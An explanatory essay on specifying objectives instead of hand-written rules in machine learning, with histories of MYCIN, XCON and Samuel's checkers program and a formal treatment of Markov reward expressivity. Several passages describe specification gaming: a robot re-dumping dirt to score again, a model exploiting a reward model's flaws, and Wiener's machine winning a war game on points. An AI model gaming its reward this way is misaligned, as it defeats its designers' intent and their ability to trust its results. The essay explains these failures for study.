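# Specifying Desired Outcomes Instead of Decision Rules in Machine Learning, and the Risks of Misspecification

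## Decision rules and desired outcomes

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer programs improve at a task by adjusting to data or experience. Developers seldom write down what such a program should do in every situation. Instead, they write down an objective, a numerical score for how good a result is, and a training process searches for behaviour that scores well. In much of early AI, by contrast, people wrote the instructions and the computer carried them out. Stating an objective lets developers automate tasks that nobody can spell out step by step, such as recognising a face. The risk is that the stated objective, which training optimises, can differ from the intended objective, which is what the designers want whether or not anyone has written it down. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification.

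Suppose a robot vacuums a floor that its sensors divide into squares. An engineer could write its behaviour as a list: if the square is dirty, clean it; if the square is clean, move to the next one; if the battery is low, return to the dock. Each item is a decision rule, an instruction for what to do in a given situation. The engineer knows in advance how the robot will act on a dirty square, and which rule to change if it acts badly there. But the engineer also has to anticipate every situation that needs its own rule, such as a dirty square with a cat asleep on it.

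The same engineer could instead give the robot a point for every gram of dirt it collects and let it practise. At first the robot moves more or less at random. Over thousands of cleaning runs, a training program makes the moves that led it to collect more dirt more likely. The resulting mapping from situations to actions is the robot's policy. (The hand-written list is also a policy, but one written by a person.) The trained policy may contain something equivalent to "if the square is dirty, clean it". It may contain habits that nobody thought of, such as going back to the front door twice as often as anywhere else because people bring in mud there. It may also contain habits that nobody wanted, such as tipping the robot's bin onto the floor to collect the same dirt again. Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming.

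### Rules written by hand

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections, was one of the best-known systems of hand-written rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reports that the original 200 rules had grown to almost 500 by 1978. Under Rule 145, if a patient has a diagnosis of meningitis, the program excludes five antibiotics, including erythromycin and vancomycin.

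Other rules led to uncertain conclusions about the infection. Under Rule 37, if an organism has not been identified with certainty and is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN gave each such conclusion a certainty factor between -1 and +1, which in this case was 0.8.

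A physician could read any of these rules in English and dispute it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the term "knowledge engineering", which came into general use around 1975, for the work of putting an expert's knowledge into a program. This work continued after the program was running. Physicians now routinely give vancomycin for bacterial meningitis, so anyone who wanted to use MYCIN today would have to find and rewrite rule 145. Large expert systems became notoriously hard to maintain for reasons like this.

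Expert systems like MYCIN belong to what philosophers and computer scientists call good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), which is built from symbols and procedures that people write. In *GOFAI*, Boden (2014) equates the label with classical, symbolic AI and warns against using "AI" to mean only that. The field has always been wider, and includes artificial neural networks, programs that evolve by variation and selection, and robots that react directly to their surroundings.

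### Samuel's checkers program

Learning programs are older than MYCIN. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated sequences of possible moves and replies, usually to a depth of at least three moves and sometimes as many as 20. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the board. Samuel supplied a list of 38 possibly relevant features, of which 16 were in use at any time, and left the program to learn which of them mattered, by how much, and whether each was good or bad.

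Samuel's program learned how to weight the features by comparing its own scores. After a move, it compared its earlier score for a position with a new score obtained by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. If the new score was lower, it gave them less. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, which he named Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost a set number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

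The weights changed a lot over a test series of 28 games. The program replaced 29 different features, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Samuel did not choose the resulting weights and could not have predicted them.

Samuel did keep control of one term in the score, the advantage in pieces, which was fixed so that the program could not alter it. He noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and further learning would only make it better at that. He called this term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". It is an early example of a stated objective, and it was already a proxy. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, but a win usually lay too far ahead for the program to reach by search, so Samuel gave it the piece advantage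 as an intermediate goal.

*Samuel's Checkers Player*, an encyclopedia entry, credits Samuel's program with the first successful use of what is now called reinforcement learning. It also records that the program once beat one of America's best players, though one game is weak evidence of mastery. In a 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that a different scoring method and better use of published expert games had greatly improved the program, but conceded that it still could not outplay the masters.

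### The vocabulary of training

A modern machine learning system consists of a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a procedure for adjusting them. Samuel's program had 16 adjustable weights at a time, while large language models have billions or more. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as changing the parameters little by little to minimise an objective function.

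An objective that measures error is usually called a loss function. Suppose the cleaning robot has a camera, and a model must classify the square in each picture as dirty or clean. People label several thousand pictures with the right answers. A common loss for one picture is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a dirty square, the loss is about 0.1 if the model put the chance of dirt at 90%, and about 2.3 if it put the chance at 10%. The training program works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Learning from examples with known answers is called supervised learning.

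Deciding where to drive is a different problem, because nobody has a list of correct moves. Here developers use reinforcement learning. The system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. Then it observes the new state and acts again. A reward function fixes which states, actions or outcomes earn what number. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

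r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The total matters more than any single reward. Suppose the robot has battery for three more moves and γ is 0.9. It can pick up one gram of dirt where it stands, after which nothing else is in reach, for a total of 1. Or it can cross two clean squares and pick up five grams from a rug on the third move, for a total of 0.9 × 0.9 × 5, or about 4. A robot that has learned well crosses the clean squares, even though no one gave it a rule about rugs.

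Rudner and Toner treat "objective function", "loss function", "cost function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent. The main difference is that training minimises a loss or a cost and maximises a reward.

### What the simple history leaves out

Some parts of the field moved from writing rules to stating objectives, though the history as a whole doesn't divide neatly into two periods. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to encode linguistic knowledge for speech recognition and instead fitted a statistical model of which words follow which. For training text, the group relied heavily on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed during an antitrust case. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, statistical methods of this kind had displaced hand-crafted rules in mainstream language processing by about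 1992.

But GOFAI programs had goals too. Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built in the 1960s, made a model of its surroundings from sensor readings and used it to plan its actions before it began to move. A planner of this type receives a description of the desired end state and searches for steps that lead there. Even MYCIN had what Shortliffe calls a goal-oriented control structure. It started from the question it had to answer and worked back through the rules whose conclusions were relevant, asking the physician for missing facts. Game programs that did not learn still chose moves to get a high score. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described the simplest of them, in which programmers gave fixed numerical weights to captured pieces, mobility and so on, and the machine played the legal move that scored highest.

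The chronology is also untidy in the other direction, since planning robots with explicit goals, such as Shakey, came decades before the mass-market cleaning robot. Rodney Brooks, who later ran the AI laboratory at MIT, thought robots should behave intelligently by interacting with their environment, much as insects do, instead of planning within a model of it as Shakey had. The company he founded with his students had millions of robot vacuum cleaners in people's homes by the early 2000s. Rules also remained in use. Companies in the 1990s kept automating their procedures with encoded rules and renamed the practice "business logic", according to Communications of the ACM.

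Outside AI, engineers have used objectives in control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines, since the mid-twentieth century. The designer of a ship's autopilot can write down an objective, such as the squared distance from the desired course plus the squared movement of the rudder, and solve for the steering rule that minimizes it.

These approaches differ in who or what produces the decision rule. MYCIN's developers wrote its rules by hand. Shakey's program made its own plans, but its developers had to describe in symbols what each action would do. An autopilot designer can derive the steering law mathematically if somebody can write the equations of the ship. In machine learning, a training process finds the policy from data or practice, which works even where nobody can write the equations, such as on a living-room floor with a cat on it. Samuel's program combined hand design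 and learning, since he chose the features and the program set their weights.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the approach these methods share the "standard model", in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds behaviour that it expects will achieve it. Russell's examples include control theory, which minimises a cost; operations research, which maximises a sum of rewards; statistics, which minimises a loss; and economics, which maximises utility. The textbook that Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995 had already grouped a wide range of systems under the theme of "intelligent agents", ranking them from simple reflex agents, with the thermostat at the bottom, up to agents that maximise a utility.

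Grouping the methods this way hides who wrote the policy, but it shows that a planner, an autopilot and a neural network can all competently pursue a badly stated objective. Russell names the model for this reason, then criticises it for assuming that people can put the right objective into the machine.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The standard model includes objectives that have little to do with results. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) classify objectives by what the score depends on. An outcome-based objective, which they call consequentialist, is a function r(o) of the outcome o alone, such as points for dirt collected. What they call a deontological objective scores the actions directly, and their example is training a system to imitate people.

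To train the cleaning robot by imitation, the company would record people vacuuming. For each recorded situation, the loss would be lower the more probability the robot gave to the move the person made. The loss would not depend on how much dirt was left, so leaving the floor cleaner than people do would not reduce it. Language models start out in much the same way, learning to predict the next word a human writer used.

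Rudner and Toner write that imitation can work well where people can easily demonstrate the behaviour, as in driving. It is limited by what people can show. An outcome-based objective does not have this limit. Marklund and colleagues write that a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They also attribute the danger of such objectives to this freedom, because it leaves the system a vast range of strategies, some of them extreme.

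Many current objectives fall somewhere between dirt collected and imitation. Marklund and colleagues mention several ways of rewarding a coding agent that writes and maintains a company's software.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right answers. A reward for each test passed depends only on the finished code, not on how the agent wrote it, so it comes close to specifying an outcome. But it covers only what a computer can check within minutes, not whether the software serves the company well over the following year.

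Human feedback is harder to classify as a decision rule or a desired outcome. People compare two results and say which is better, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of judgements about which of two videos looked more like one. A backflip is a movement, so the judges were rating the robot's behaviour and its result at the same time. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they rate what the chatbot did, but not what readers later do with the advice.

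In this setting, a constitution is a written set of principles from which developers derive a reward, for instance by having a second model grade each answer against them. Some principles, such as avoiding harm, concern effects, while others, such as honesty, concern how the system acts regardless of the effects. Using a constitution therefore most closely resembles scoring actions.

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless count all three as outcome-based. They can do so because an "outcome" in their coding example is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. If a forbidden act leaves a trace in that record, a designer can express the ban by giving a low score to every record that contains the trace. Under such a broad definition, almost any rule about conduct can be restated as a desired outcome, which makes the distinction between the two less useful.

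A more practical test is whether the system can raise its score by finding a way of acting that nobody demonstrated. This is possible with unit tests, human feedback and constitutions, but not with pure imitation. By that test, Marklund and colleagues are right to count the first three as specifying desired outcomes, even when the constitution's text describes only conduct.

### Wiener's warning

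Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw the difficulty while Samuel's results were new. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Checkers programs that revised their own weights after studying past games could already beat their programmers, and he thought they showed originality both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. He also thought this kind of programming left the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reached its conclusions.

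Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot efficiently interfere with, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers often repeat the line without the condition about interference. Wiener was thinking of machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. He compared them to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener also gave a more plausible example from industry, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

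Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them to train it. It would have to train on a war game, as officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. Wiener warned that if those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine would likely find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

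## The case for stating outcomes, and what is given up

Stating an objective makes sense for a task only if three conditions all hold. First, experts cannot list all the rules they use, so hand-written rules fall short. Second, people can check a result more easily than they can describe how to get it, so their checks can guide training. Third, a search with enough computing power finds a better policy than people would write.

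### Rules that experts cannot list

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the first premise its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this kind of knowledge tacit. For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side they are falling to, along a curve whose radius increases with the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

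People who built expert systems had a related problem, which they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Getting knowledge out of experts was so slow that it limited what the programs could do. One example is XCON (originally R1), which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from about 400 components for one model, so most orders were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to work out which parts were missing and where everything should go. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed.

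In *The Formative Years*, McDermott (1981) describes how he built XCON at Carnegie Mellon University. An engineer at Digital explained the task to him and gave him two manuals. About three person-months went into a prototype with some 250 rules, which could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output on harder orders to experts, who pointed out the mistakes. Each conversation led to several new rules, one to correct the mistake and others that the mistake had brought to the expert's mind. Five months later XCON had about 750 rules.

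The experts swore that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as fixed routines. They had left things out, and his team later replaced the routines with rules. He concluded that experts could apparently supply missing knowledge only when they saw the program go wrong without it.

This is a weaker claim than Polanyi's. Digital's experts could state a rule once a mistake prompted them, so patience and money could overcome the difficulty. Most people can't state how they recognise a face, however much they are prompted. The first premise is therefore strongest for perception and movement, and weaker for office work like Digital's.

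XCON also took a lot of work to keep up to date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week, in a program that was getting harder to change. But much of this work was needed because Digital kept changing its products, which had little to do with tacit knowledge. A trained system would also have needed new data each time the products changed.

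Despite the upkeep, XCON paid off. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Written rules suit tasks that people already understand well. At AT&T, a program called PROSE configured telephone equipment using rules that engineers could take from their own drawings. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so the number of one kind cannot exceed seven minus the number of the other. Engineers can write that rule down without training a neural network to discover it. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that specifications prepared by hand used to take one to two weeks to reach the factory. PROSE could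 send a valid order at the push of a button, even though some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's.

In *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon defends written rules for legal decisions. Writing before the current generation of language models, he put the accuracy of rule-based programs at often above 90% and that of most learned ones at around 80%. Those figures come from different kinds of case and are now mainly of historical interest. His other argument, that a court has to give reasons, has aged better. One learned program correctly predicted 79% of a set of human rights rulings, but its only explanation was lists of frequent words, including "court", "applicant" and "January".

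### Results that are easy to check

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes much longer than checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, nobody can write down the method for recognizing a face, but anyone who knows the person in the picture can tell whether the program got the name right.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, used this difference to explain which jobs computers take over. In the 1980s, he argued, the best predictor was whether somebody could specify a task as a simple procedure, as with bookkeeping or typing. For trained systems, it is whether somebody can verify the result. He gives three conditions: the system must be able to start a new attempt, it must be able to make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each one. A mathematics problem with a known answer meets all three. Karpathy thinks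 this is why language models have improved so unevenly, with mathematics and code ahead of creative and strategic work. Where nobody can verify the result, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that what the model learned elsewhere carries over.

One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable task is the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that exactly, but it cannot so easily measure whether the viewers are glad they watched. A task can therefore meet all three of his conditions even when what people care about meets none of them.

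Many valued results are also slow or expensive to check. When Digital tested XCON on 50 orders, six experts spent 8 hours checking the first order, 2 hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. That was practical for a test, but training needs far more checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems whose answers software could check. The batch sizes given in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) imply that software graded about 5.3 million answers. At an hour each, Digital's team would have needed about 600 years, working day and night.

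Even automatic checks can take too long. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation was slow, and their model improved little at it. They proposed running the evaluations in parallel with training. By November 2025, Karpathy was listing code among the tasks that progress fastest, so it seems that engineering can reduce the problem of slow evaluation.

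Disagreement about what counts as correct is harder to remove by engineering. Bench-Capon argues that in law, no independent fact shows whether a judge's new rule is correct. The rule succeeds if it survives appeal and other lawyers come to endorse it, which may take years. Past decisions are a poor substitute for such a fact. He cites an official British report that put the error rate in decisions on one disability benefit at 50%, so a system that learned to match those decisions perfectly would be wrong half the time.

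Sometimes the facts exist but hardly anyone can check them. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the software developer Tim Bray read his AI-written biography on the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and found many subtle errors that only he would have noticed. Some of the references did not support the text, but a grader that only checked whether each claim had a reference would have passed those claims.

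### Search against human knowledge

The best-known defence of the third premise is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a pattern he finds throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later, progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from a rival method that uses much more computation for search or learning. He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

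Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess only partly supports his argument. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions, but Bench-Capon points out that it scored them with a function that chess experts had supplied.

Go is a better example. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules of the game and a reward of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Its neural network took the board position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated lines of play, which usually found a better move than the network did alone. After the game, training adjusted the network so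 that its probabilities came closer to the results of the search and its estimates came closer to the actual outcome. The improved network then made later searches stronger.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human players learn early.

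The 100 to 0 score was only partly due to learning without human examples, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to predict human experts' moves and the other by self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training.

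Go is also unusually favourable to this approach. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and the stated objective, winning, is the same as the intended one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained using a similar idea on a wider set of problems, in mathematics, coding and logic. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which scored the reasoning itself. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for code, whether the program passed a set of tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers.

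For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training program then compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, that a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all 16 have the correct format. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, along with all the reasoning that led to them, whether or not it was sound. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

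The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although no one had written a rule requiring this. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that in 2025 this kind of training became a standard major stage in building language models.

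The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that machine learning still depends on human ingenuity, but in different places. The networks that label images work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also collect the training examples, write the labels and choose the training method. Brooks wanted to count all of this work, along with the money and electricity, as part of what a learned solution requires.

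Later evidence supports him on where the ingenuity went. In AlphaGo Zero, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the rating scale used for Go and chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including a lot of mathematics and code and, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, answers written by OpenAI's models. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* suggests that the same training would have failed on older models that had seen no instruction-style examples. So the search was, to a considerable extent, choosing among ways of reasoning that people had already written down.

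Worries about cost have held up less well. In AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, a Stanford panel in 2021 sensibly called both extremes of the dispute straw men. But it also thought that the dominance of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might be ending, in part because models could not keep growing so fast. The largest language model it mentioned had 175 billion parameters, while the base model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion.

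Sutton and Brooks can both be right, since Sutton's claim is about how to find the policy and Brooks's is about how much human work surrounds the search. The third premise depends only on Sutton's claim. But Brooks's point affects where to look for mistakes, because people who no longer write the policy still write the objective and choose the data, and can introduce errors through either.

### How the two kinds of system fail

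When XCON made a mistake, the people who maintained it could usually find out why. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and an engineer traced each report to its cause. The reports divided about evenly between wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order data, and confusion on the part of the person reporting the problem. Somebody was responsible for fixing each of these causes.

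Missing rules are the typical weakness of such programs. At first, XCON had no rules for arranging cabinets in a room, so it placed them in a straight line in a room of unlimited length and could not work out the exact length of some cables. McDermott's team solved this by adding about 100 rules.

Tracing faults gets harder as a program grows. XCON compared all its rules with the situation at every step, and when several applied, it tended to use the most specific one. A new rule could therefore stop an old one from taking effect. McDermott's team rewrote the program when it had only 750 rules, partly because its knowledge had become convoluted.

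Brooks describes a neural network, trained for self-driving cars, that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He thinks people avoid this error because they know stop signs are red, while the network had not learned to work out an object's colour from the pixels in a picture. His explanation is plausible, but a neural network has no list of rules, so developers cannot confirm it by reading the rules or fix the error by adding one about red signs. They can add pictures of damaged signs to the training data, train again and test whether the new network does better.

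The stop sign case is like XCON's missing rules, since both systems met a situation their makers had not prepared them for. When a system is trained on outcomes, it can also fail while scoring well. DeepSeek found this when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, partly on scores from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Longer training on those scores could have taught R1 to exploit that second model's flaws in ways nobody had programmed, just as AlphaGo Zero learned new corner sequences that nobody had programmed. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

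But a system with no training can also be misspecified, doing what its makers asked for and still getting the wrong result. About 20% of the orders that reached Digital's factories were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this. The factory normally assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover parts as spares. Every rule in XCON had worked as written, but its plans for these orders were useless for assembly. McDermott was shocked, because completing orders was one of the main reasons for building the program.

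We cannot tell from one program how common such cases were, but this one narrows the contrast. XCON added parts because people had written rules for adding them, so anyone who knew the rules could have predicted it. XCON did not look for other ways to complete an order, but a system trained with a reward for every complete order might have, for instance by deleting every item that needed a missing part. McDermott and two colleagues fixed the problem with less than a month's work by adding about 50 rules that made XCON configure such orders a second time, leaving out the parts that depended on missing ones.

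The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its reward did not discourage either problem. DeepSeek could not write a rule into the policy requiring a single language. For DeepSeek-R1, it instead added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the right language, along with examples of more readable reasoning. In separate experiments, the language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems. The reward was also another proxy, this time for readability, since text entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

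## What a reward function can and cannot express

DeepSeek turned "answer in one language" into a number, though an imperfect one. Reinforcement learning assumes that designers can do this for any goal. Sutton stated this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives as it acts. If the hypothesis is false, designers cannot express some goals as a reward of this kind, however carefully they write it.

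With states and actions written in, the discounted total that training maximises is

E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the agent's starting state and a₀ is the action it takes there. One step later the state is s₁ and the action is a₁, and so on. The function r assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. E is the expected value, the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. Researchers call r a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

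### A task that no Markov reward captures

A Markov reward can always express a goal if the designer knows the right action for every state. The reward can be +1 for that action and −1 for any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. But this reward only restates decision rules as numbers, so it gives up the main advantage of specifying an outcome. Goals that leave the agent some choice are harder to express.

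*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways. A designer can name a set of acceptable policies and reject all the others, rank policies (for example, as great, good or to be avoided), or rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A trajectory ranking might put reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps first and reaching a halfway point in under twenty second. A reward captures the task if the totals it produces put the policies or trajectories in the right order. Abel and colleagues proved that, under each definition, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

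Their simplest proof needs only two states with two actions each. Suppose a delivery robot carries two identical parcels down a corridor with a shop on each side. It stops twice and each time leaves one parcel on the left or the right. Each shop should get one parcel, in either order, so the acceptable policies are exactly those that choose different sides at the two stops.

Let the reward at the first stop be p for left and q for right, and at the second stop x for left and y for right. The four policies then earn these totals:

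| First stop | Second stop | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | p + γy | yes |
| right | left | q + γx | yes |
| left | left | p + γx | no |
| right | right | q + γy | no |

Both acceptable policies have to beat both unacceptable ones. In particular,

p + γy > p + γx

q + γx > q + γy

Adding the two inequalities gives

p + q + γx + γy > p + q + γx + γy

which is impossible, because the two sides are the same. No choice of p, q, x, y and γ avoids this.

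A designer who tries anyway can only favor one acceptable policy by putting the other at a disadvantage. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 for left at the first stop and 1 for right at the second gives left-right a total of 1.9. But right-left gets 0, less than the unacceptable policies left-left (1) and right-right (0.9).

Abel and colleagues' proofs also give a more general reason. If a Markov reward captures a set of acceptable policies, it must be possible to get from any of them to the best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. Getting from left-right to right-left takes two changes, and either one alone sends both parcels to the same shop, which is unacceptable.

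The task becomes easy to express once the reward can depend on history. The robot gets no reward at the first stop. At the second, it gets 1 if it puts the parcel on the opposite side from the first parcel, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies now earn γ and both unacceptable ones earn 0.

The designer can get the same result by putting the memory into the state. The second stop becomes two states, "left shop served" and "right shop served", and the reward is Markov again. Reward machines, which are small diagrams that track what has happened so far, do this systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so that standard training methods work. It extends them to noisy rewards, because the original machines could only output fixed amounts.

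Other formal languages have different limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express a two-state ordering that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens "always" or "eventually", can also express that ordering, but it cannot express some orderings that Markov rewards can.

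It is hard to judge how often designers run into this limit. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. A later overview, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), restates the theorem as if every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward can express. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions a Markov reward can capture any set of acceptable policies.

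A more practical result in the 2021 paper is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters to designers who do not know where their system will run.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals do have a Markov reward. They describe a goal by preferences between histories, where a history is the record of everything the agent observed and did. Because chance plays a part, the designer has to compare lotteries, which produce various histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

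- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, likes P at least as much as R.
- Independence: a designer who prefers P to Q still does so when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same lottery R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

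Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. This function is enough to define a reward that depends on history. The reward for each step is the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In the worst case, calculating the reward requires remembering the entire past.

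For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible futures, F and G, and put the same step t in front of both. Under the axiom, this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. In terms of utility,

u(t, then F) − u(t, then G) = γ(t) × [u(F) − u(G)]

If G is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of the step t alone, this becomes

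u(t, then F) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(F)

Applying the same equation to each step of F in turn produces a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a Markov reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold. They have published a version of the proof that a computer can check. Their discount factor can change from step to step, and a designer who requires a fixed γ can express fewer preferences.

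The parcel task breaks the fifth axiom. At the second stop, right is better than left after a parcel on the left, but worse after a parcel on the right. Multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it, but cannot reverse it.

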